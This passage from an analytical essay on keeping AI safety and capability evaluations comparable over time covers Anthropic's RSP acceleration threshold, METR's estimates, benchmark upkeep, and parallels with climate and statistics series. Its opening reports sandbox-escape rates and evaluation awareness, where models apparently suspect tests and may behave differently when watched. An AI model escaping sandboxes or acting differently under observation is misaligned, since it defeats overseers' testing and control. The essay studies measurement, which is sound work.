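Developers are well placed to make this kind of comparison. The card of 1 September had no section on sandbox escapes, so Anthropic probably ran the test on Mythos 5 later. The fall from 39% is too large to be noise in any test of reasonable size. The difference between 3.3% and 3.1% is almost no evidence of a real change, since Anthropic would need about 62,000 scenarios for each model to distinguish those rates.

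The comparison is weaker if newer models suspect a test more often, because they may then behave better than in ordinary use. Anthropic tries to measure this suspicion in a separate evaluation, its automated behavioural audit. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript, and a judge rates the evidence from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means the suspicion seems to have influenced a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports ratings of 6 or more for 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

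The essay objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether suspicion made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Even a moderate effect could change how two models rank. If the same percentages applied to the sandbox test, and a suspicious model never broke out, Mythos 5.2 would have broken out in 5.4% of the scenarios where it wasn't suspicious (3.1 ÷ 0.57), compared with 5.2% for Opus 5.5 (3.3 ÷ 0.64). The newer model would then look slightly worse instead of slightly better.

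Suspicion is a less likely explanation for the fall from 39%, because it would have to prevent the behaviour in about 92% of scenarios, and in the audit it influenced choices in fewer than half of the transcripts. But the rate of suspicion depends heavily on the test and on what counts as suspicion. The UK's AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Most of the improvement is probably still real, because a model can consider that possibility without acting on it, but Anthropic would have to measure suspicion's effect on behaviour to be sure.

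### A threshold that needs a baseline

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on severe risks, includes a threshold that requires a baseline for past AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026. The company meets the threshold if its models' capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the speedup comes from AI doing the research rather than from faster growth in computing power. In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

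From August to October 2026, METR investigated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In April, Anthropic had clarified the name in a correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview so that readers wouldn't confuse AECI with the public index.

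The estimate is a ratio of two growth rates:

acceleration = index points per year since October 2025 ÷ index points per year from March 2024 to October 2025

Estimates of acceleration depend on old scores as much as new ones. If models gained 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 in the later one, progress sped up by a factor of 1.9. If better data then showed that the earlier gain was 12 points a year, that factor would drop to 1.6, although nothing about the recent models had changed.

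| Analysis | Recent growth compared with earlier growth |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower result with all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would be a fault in the baseline, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

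The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Internal models give a more current picture of what the company can build. But if the earlier period contains only released models, adding internal ones to the later period could exaggerate the acceleration, because they enter the series before their release dates.

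Cotra, who didn't work on the investigation, concludes from it that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That depends partly on how the second condition is read. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If growth is 1.9 times the earlier rate, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised growth to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. This is enough if the total must double and AI must be a plausible main cause, but not if AI alone must double the rate. The Opus 5.5 card, which denied in September that there was a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration", seems to use the stricter reading.

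Anthropic's own estimates were also close to the threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's public report in August described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called exceeding 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. When uncertainty is this wide, an estimate with its range is much more informative than a yes-or-no verdict.

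The thresholds also changed in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to those for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. An earlier report, from February, relied partly on a staff survey, which METR (2026) considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. The verdicts in the two reports can't be compared directly because they are based on different thresholds and different evidence.

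### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and internal models' benchmark scores, along with its own estimates of how much AI speeds up its work. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence and, in an explanation METR quotes, said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra writes that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing the continued acceleration to AI, and Mowshowitz adds that they also include the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

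Anthropic's reason is credible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would help its competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Still, outsiders can check little beyond the benchmark index. If a different team repeats the investigation in 2028 and gets a different answer, it will need the redacted material to tell whether Anthropic changed or the method did.

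### Why public safety tests go unmaintained

Developers could avoid some of these problems by using public safety tests, provided someone else maintains them. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built such tests, four of whom worked in industry at the time. Only one regularly updated a benchmark. The other four had made no updates since publication and did not plan to make any.

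The interviewees knew about contamination and saturation. Only one of them made updates, and that person estimated an expiry date for each set of questions. Another planned to maintain a benchmark but gave up because they could not tell whether anyone was using it. New data were also hard to get, and nobody was offering the time and money the work required.

The industry interviewees relied on their companies' internal tests. These tests draw on attempts to provoke bad behaviour, records of real use and user complaints, and they change constantly. This makes them good for finding new problems but poor for measuring whether an old one has become rarer.

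Five people, mostly from the researchers' own network, can't represent the whole field. But their account is consistent with the many benchmarks that research groups publish and then stop maintaining. Li and colleagues note that no established norms exist for when to revise or retire a safety test. They propose shared rules, with saturation as one possible trigger, and suggest that a body such as NIST collect information on which benchmarks companies use. Maintainers would have a better case for funding if they knew that a developer relied on their test.

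### Old weights and legal duties

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to run new tests on old models, though outside researchers would still need the company's permission. Their access can be short even for a new model. METR had ten working days to test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

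California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. It doesn't prescribe particular tests or require developers to repeat the tests they ran on the previous model, so they can comply without producing a series of results that can be compared over time.

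The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with its AI Act, calls for state-of-the-art evaluations, which could encourage developers to replace old tests. The code also lets a developer do less work for a model that is no riskier than one it has already assessed. To use this option, the developer must compare the two models' benchmark results. This is the closest the code comes to requiring a baseline, but it covers one pair of models at a time and doesn't require developers to keep the same test for years.

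### The developer's incentives

A developer has good reasons to keep a series. It needs to know whether new training has made a model worse, and it can run old models more easily than anyone else. Anthropic also publishes unfavourable comparisons. Its September system cards report that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests to coding and computer-use agents less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic would probably have left these results out if it used system cards only as advertising.

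The incentives are less reassuring when crossing a threshold may bring extra safety work or pressure to slow down, since a new test or a different baseline can move the result to the other side. The bias could also go the other way. Rapid progress may appeal to investors, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited AI's growing role in building AI when he called on the industry to slow down in September.

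Outside evaluators can offset some of this by repeating tests that the developer doesn't control. METR gave Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 the same task of making a small language model train faster. But METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks.

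## Funding, versioning, secrecy and incentives across the cases

The eight cases differ most in who pays for the series and who needs its next result:

| Series | Who pays, and for how long | What happens when the instrument changes | Protection | Who loses if the series breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa | Grants and agency budgets, mostly short | NOAA recalculates old values from raw data | Nothing to hide; two laboratories check each other | Climate scientists, governments |
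| Plankton survey | Several public funders, a few years at a time | The old method continues beside new sensors | Nothing to hide; an archive allows recounts | Fisheries and environment ministries |
| Unemployment and prices | National budgets, usually yearly | Overlap samples and chain-linking | Fixed procedures and career staff | Pensioners, bondholders, central banks |
| US school assessment | Congress, yearly; the law requires some tests | Similar groups take the old and new versions | Secret questions, low stakes | States (main tests); mostly researchers (long-term trend) |
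| METR's time horizon | Donations | METR re-tests some models and shows both versions | About 85% of tasks private | Forecasters and policymakers |
| Inspect Evals | Short government contracts, some donations | A new version number marks a break | Little, since the library is open | Evaluators who need old scores |
| AILuminate | Member fees and sponsors | Old grades become "obsolete" | Hidden prompts, secret judges | Buyers who rely on grades |
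| Developers' own tests | The developer, for as long as it chooses | The developer decides | Many tests private | The developer's safety staff, the public |

METR's series, Inspect Evals and AILuminate all began in 2024 or 2025, while the four programmes outside AI go back at least to 1969. We therefore know a lot about how the older programmes cope with budget cuts and very little about how the AI ones would.

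### Funding in a hostile year

Grants have kept the carbon dioxide and plankton records going much longer than the original funders intended. Both nearly ended when a science funder lost interest, and both survived because another part of government agreed to pay. This was possible partly because the sums were small. The American ocean sensors cost far more and had only one sponsor, and their record now has a gap.

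A legal requirement mainly protects the specific measurements it covers. In 2025, NAEP kept the reading and mathematics tests that Congress requires but lost the next round of its oldest series. During the government shutdown that autumn, BLS recalled staff to finish the price index that Social Security needed by a legal deadline, but nobody collected October's prices.

Member fees haven't been tested in a similar way. MLCommons grades chatbots from some of the companies that help design its benchmark, and a member company unhappy with its grades could stop paying. Donations got Inspect Evals through a shortfall in 2025, but two of the donors said a larger funder should take over. On this evidence, the safest source of money is several funders that each use the data, and a legal requirement also helps if it names the series itself.

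*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of organisations that evaluate AI systems in Africa, argues that project grants are poorly suited to this work. Individual projects have produced good evaluations, but once the money runs out, nobody is responsible for testing a model's next update. None of the cases it documents combines dedicated computing power, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, although Kenya's AI safety institute has the team and the mandate. The paper also calls for renewable, multi-year access to developers' models. Even a well-funded team can't continue a series of measurements if the developer withdraws access.

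Rising costs have moved some independent testing to private companies. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives the example of Artificial Analysis, which can afford to test many models but publishes only some of its data. Paying customers might fund its measurements for years, but if the company closed, outsiders could continue only the measurements it had published.

### Climate science's rules for changing an instrument

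The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS), an international programme that coordinates climate measurements, has ten principles for keeping long records usable. They are based on a list that Karl and colleagues proposed in 1995. The National Research Council's *Adequacy of Climate Observing Systems* (1999) recommended that list to US agencies after finding that gaps and inaccuracies seriously limited what scientists could conclude from existing records. According to GCOS, the countries in the UN climate convention adopted a short version of the GCOS principles in 1999 and the full version in 2003.

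GCOS's *About Essential Climate Variables* gives the current text, from 2024. This table compares six of its requirements with AI practice:

| GCOS principle | AI practice | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the effect of a change before making it | METR measured the effect of its new tasks and software; OpenAI dropped two coding tests without a conversion | Rarely |
| Run old and new instruments together for long enough to measure the difference | METR and Terminal-Bench ran some models on both versions | Sometimes |
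| Document instruments, procedures and changes as carefully as the data | Inspect Evals numbers its changes; METR's correction of March 2026 left the version number the same | Partly |
| Trace calibration to standard units or reference measurements | METR uses human working time; most safety tests have only their own scale | Rarely |
| Preserve data and reprocess them as methods improve | METR recalculated old results; *The Moving Target* had kept only totals | Partly |
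| Keep long-running systems going | Four of the five test makers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* had made no updates | Rarely |

Climate science doesn't fully meet these principles either. The principles use "should" rather than "shall", and when GCOS presented the update at the UN climate conference in 2024, countries only "noted" it and encouraged one another to consider it. In a plan for space agencies, GCOS acknowledges that the long-term continuity of some satellite observations "is not assured". Still, climate science has a written rule against swapping an instrument without an overlap, while AI evaluators have no comparable rule.

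The overlap principle needs some adapting for AI. Climate instruments have to overlap for a long time because air and sea change with the seasons. A model with fixed weights doesn't change, so running it for another year on both versions of a test would add little. AI evaluators instead need to run old and new models from several developers on both versions, because a revision can raise some models' scores much more than others'.

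AI testing is probably furthest behind in calibration. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% report mainly or only the share of passes or failures. Only 36 distinguish levels of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. If a team rates harm from 1 to 5 by its own judgement, a later team can't tell whether its 3 means the same as the first team's. By contrast, NOAA can re-measure a cylinder of gas from pressures, temperatures and volumes, regardless of who measured it before.

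Evaluators also need a baseline for costs to tell whether newer agents are more economical. *AstaBench* (2025), a test of AI agents for scientific research, converts each agent's usage into dollars with a saved list of model prices. Because these prices are fixed, an agent looks cheaper only if it uses less or uses cheaper models. A consumer price index does the reverse, fixing quantities so that only prices can change it.

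### Why AI tests leak and air doesn't

Climate programmes can be completely open about their methods, because publishing how NOAA's manometer or the plankton recorder works doesn't change the air or the plankton. GCOS also asks these programmes to give users open access to their data, including raw data. People can react to a measurement, as households in the parallel unemployment survey may have done, but they gain little by learning the questions in advance.

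School tests are closer to AI tests because pupils can learn the answers. NAEP limits this by giving each pupil only a few questions and reporting no scores for pupils or schools. Neither protection works well in AI. A model usually takes the whole test, and if its training data included the answers, every copy of the model has been trained on them.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites reports that companies have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on tests such as the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a check of 17 agent benchmarks in which seven had no held-out items and only five of the other ten had suitable ones.

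Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of how a test wears out:

usefulness next year = (1 − loss rate) × usefulness this year + usefulness of new questions

A test loses a larger share of its usefulness each year as models improve and more questions leak. Suppose new questions add 30 units of usefulness a year. If the test loses 60% of its usefulness each year, it settles at 50 units, where the yearly loss equals what the new questions add. If secrecy cuts the loss to 40%, it settles at 75 units. Without new questions, secrecy slows the decline toward zero but doesn't stop it.

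Esposito and Zhang conclude that a test's owner should hide the questions currently in use but be open about everything else, including who runs the test, how experts write the questions, how the owner checks for contamination and when it retires old questions. This seems right, but their model assumes that open procedures improve a test, so it isn't evidence that they do.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI's engineers found hundreds of broken tasks in public coding tests because they could read the tasks. A secret test may have as many, but fewer people are able to notice them. If the owner of a secret AI test published some questions after use, as NAEP does, researchers could check those questions for mistakes later, provided the owner kept enough unpublished questions to link the next version to the current one.

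### Who gains from a baseline

A baseline is what economists call a public good. One person can use it without leaving less for others, and the provider can't easily keep it from people who don't pay. For example, once METR publishes a time horizon for an old model, anyone can compare a new model with it.

Esposito and Zhang explain why this leads to too little spending. A test maker keeps investing until another dollar brings it only a dollar of benefit. If the maker gets a share *α* of the total benefit, it stops when

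*α* × total benefit of the last dollar = $1

With a share of *α* = 0.1, the last dollar spent still produces $10 of total benefit, so much more spending would be worthwhile. The share is probably smaller for a baseline than for a new test, because a new test can bring its makers publications and attention straight away, while an old result mostly helps whoever makes the next comparison.

Users bound by law or contract are a partial solution because they can't stop using an index when they dislike the result. The Social Security Administration, for example, can't raise pensions in line with a different price measure. But such users may need very little from an index. Holders of inflation-linked bonds needed only an agreed number for October 2025, and a formula supplied one.

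AI developers are free to choose which tests they use, and they don't always gain from a new one. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, point out that developers have little reason to retire a test on which their models lead, and that a change can invalidate their earlier claims. But a company whose model does badly on the old test has a reason to want a new one. Esposito and Zhang expect companies to influence results mainly by affecting which abilities a test covers and when it drops questions. A rule that named the tests in advance would remove much of developers' freedom to choose.

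Governments could impose such a rule in return for support. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that developers who receive substantial public computing power under the government's IndiaAI Mission should have to report scores on a set list of tests. They would also disclose the version, prompts and tools, and repeat the tests when they update a model. The government would review the list regularly, so the rule would also need to require an overlap whenever a test is replaced.

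Legislatures could require all large developers to repeat a fixed test across many generations of models. A January 2026 guide from METR covers four sets of rules for frontier AI, from California, New York, Illinois and the EU. The Californian law and the EU code don't require this. If they did, regulators would legally need the baseline, as Social Security needs the price index.

### Four proposals and who would pay

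**Recording and locking versions.** San Joaquin and colleagues want every version of a test to have a permanent identifier, like those that journals give to articles, and want anyone who mentions the test to state the version. This costs maintainers almost nothing. But an identifier preserves only what somebody deposits, and many agent tests also need particular software, websites or a commercial judge model. Because the makers of a test usually move on, a public archive should store all of that for decades, with funding from a research council or a government institute. Nobody can lock a commercial judge without its developer's help, which is a good reason to use an open one.

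**Published change logs.** *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well AI systems check the claims in long research reports. The test's maintainers keep a snapshot of each version and a log of changes, and tie every result to a version. Logging a change is cheap, but measuring its effect on the scores costs more because someone has to run several models on both versions. Whoever pays for the revision should also pay for this measurement, and can require it in the contract, as the US government did with NAEP's contractor after the reading anomaly.

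**Hidden check questions.** Huang and colleagues also planted claims with known answers among those they asked experts to label. These checks made up a quarter of the items, with four false claims for every true one. The experts were judging reports in their own fields but labeled only 60.8% of the checks correctly. When AI systems challenged their labels with evidence and the experts decided who was right, their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds.

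Hidden checks of scorers' accuracy matter for any long series with human scorers. If the scorers' accuracy falls from one year to the next, a change in the models' scores may have come from the scorers. The same checks would work for a judge model. This is the most expensive of the four proposals to maintain because it takes experts' time. Government institutes are the most suitable funders because they need to trust the scores and don't sell models.

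*DeepFact* changes the test's answers in response to these challenges before scoring the system that made them, so a system that argues persuasively for a wrong answer could improve its own score. The researchers rely on the auditor to prevent this. To compare systems over time, evaluators would have to rescore older systems' saved answers against the latest version of the test.

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons to retire all or part of a test, including saturation, contamination and too many errors in the answer key. They propose that the EU's AI Office review tests of dangerous abilities, publish a list of retired tests with the reasons, and hear appeals. The AI Office would pay for the list. Developers would pay to update their published results, which the proposal would require for models they sell in the EU.

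The rules would stop companies from advertising scores on worn-out tests, but they could also interrupt long-running series of measurements. In an illustrative notice for SWE-bench, San Joaquin and colleagues tell users that historical results are "no longer valid for comparison" and recommend a replacement, though they do allow authorised research on retired tests. A better rule would allow a test to be retired only after several models had taken both it and its successor.

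These proposals would be more useful if evaluators also shared their results. Hugging Face complains that companies, academics and auditors pay separately for nearly the same runs because most publish only a single score. It promotes a common format for detailed results. Esposito and Zhang call for a "benchmark observatory", a shared store of data on scores, question difficulty and contamination over time. For secret tests, the observatory could publish each model's result on each question, identifying the questions only by number.

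### Are fixed AI tests worth keeping?

There is a serious argument for allowing breaks in AI measurement series. The newsletter Understanding AI gives OpenAI's scores on the MMLU knowledge test as 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would suggest cheating. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. They would have learned almost nothing about progress by continuing to run the test on their best models.

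Harder tests don't last long either. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls for more long tasks. In a reply, a METR employee wrote that a set of long coding tasks built with Epoch AI seemed to have become partly saturated during development. Another commenter wrote that measuring how long humans took on METR's earlier tasks had required several researcher-years and produced only incomplete data. This commenter expected the difficulty of making and timing tasks to grow exponentially, until "it's not worth maintaining time horizon in its original form anymore".

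Esposito and Zhang also expect costs to rise, because few experts can write questions hard enough to distinguish between the best models. On micro1, a platform that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation, the pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The platform has a commercial interest in expert work being valuable, but a higher premium for harder tasks is plausible.

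An old test can also distract from new dangers. Yu and colleagues classified 170 of 210 safety benchmarks as tests of risks that researchers already understand, and only two as tests for entirely unforeseen behaviour. If money is short, funding more tests for unforeseen behaviour may do more good than asking the same questions for a tenth year.

These are good reasons not to rely on fixed tests for measuring the most capable models, but weaker reasons to abandon continuity altogether, partly because new measures also become unreliable. For example, METR ran a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up experienced developers. It now considers the method unreliable because some developers declined to take part in the follow-up or left out work that they expected AI to speed up. Spending everything on new measures would produce a series of results that nobody could compare with one another.

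A small fixed core would also be cheap. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the June 2026 cost of running three leading models once through each of five agent tests. The 15 figures range from $64 to $2,270 and average about $770. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports about $40,000 for nine models on nine tests, or roughly $500 for each combination. A behaviour test can cost about the same. *ScrapeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents obey the law when they collect data from websites, cost $7,815.90 for six models, or about $1,300 each.

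Repetition makes these tests expensive. Hugging Face calculates that running everything on the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Question-and-answer tests are much cheaper because researchers have cut some of them to a hundredth of their size or less and still got nearly the same ranking. Agent tests shrink only by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

Here is a possible annual budget for ten new models and five older reference models, with every agent test run five times. The staff costs are a guess:

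| Part of the core | Calculation | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three agent tests of ability | 15 models × 3 tests × 5 runs × $1,000 | $225,000 |
| One agent test of behaviour | 15 models × 5 runs × $1,300 | $97,500 |
| Short question-and-answer tests | 15 models × $100 | $1,500 |
| Two engineers | 2 × $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Total | | $724,000 |

This is roughly what Ralph Keeling's programme received each year before the NSF stopped funding it. The figure excludes the most expensive kinds of test, such as PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce research papers and one pass costs about $9,500. It also excludes new human timings and new questions, which a fixed core doesn't need.

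Shi and colleagues save more with software that predicts whether an agent will succeed and stops the run early. This cuts the number of steps by 13% to 26% and changes scores by only one or two points on average. It is probably unsuitable for a long series, however, because the software is trained on runs of past agents. Its predictions may be wrong for a new generation that works differently, and the error would look like a change in ability.

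The core would be most useful for measuring behaviour. A capability test that every model passes reveals little about differences between the best models, but a behaviour test in which recent models never break a rule can still show that a new one does. If a new model broke the rules in 2% of runs, evaluators would have a 20% chance of seeing no violations in 80 independent runs, but only a 0.03% chance in 400. An easy capability test is still useful for smaller models that anyone can download, because it shows when they reach a level that only the best models once had.

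The five reference models would reveal faults in the instrument. If all five scored 3 points lower than the year before, the likely cause would be the software, the servers or the judge, and evaluators could find the fault before drawing conclusions about the new models. When evaluators introduced a harder test, they could run it on the same five and some of the new models, so that they had scores from the same models on both tests.

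The core couldn't show that the best models lack a dangerous ability, and it would miss dangers that nobody thought of when choosing the tests. Most of an evaluation budget should therefore still go to new tests. The UK's institute spends an average of £60 million a year, and the core would take about 1% of that.
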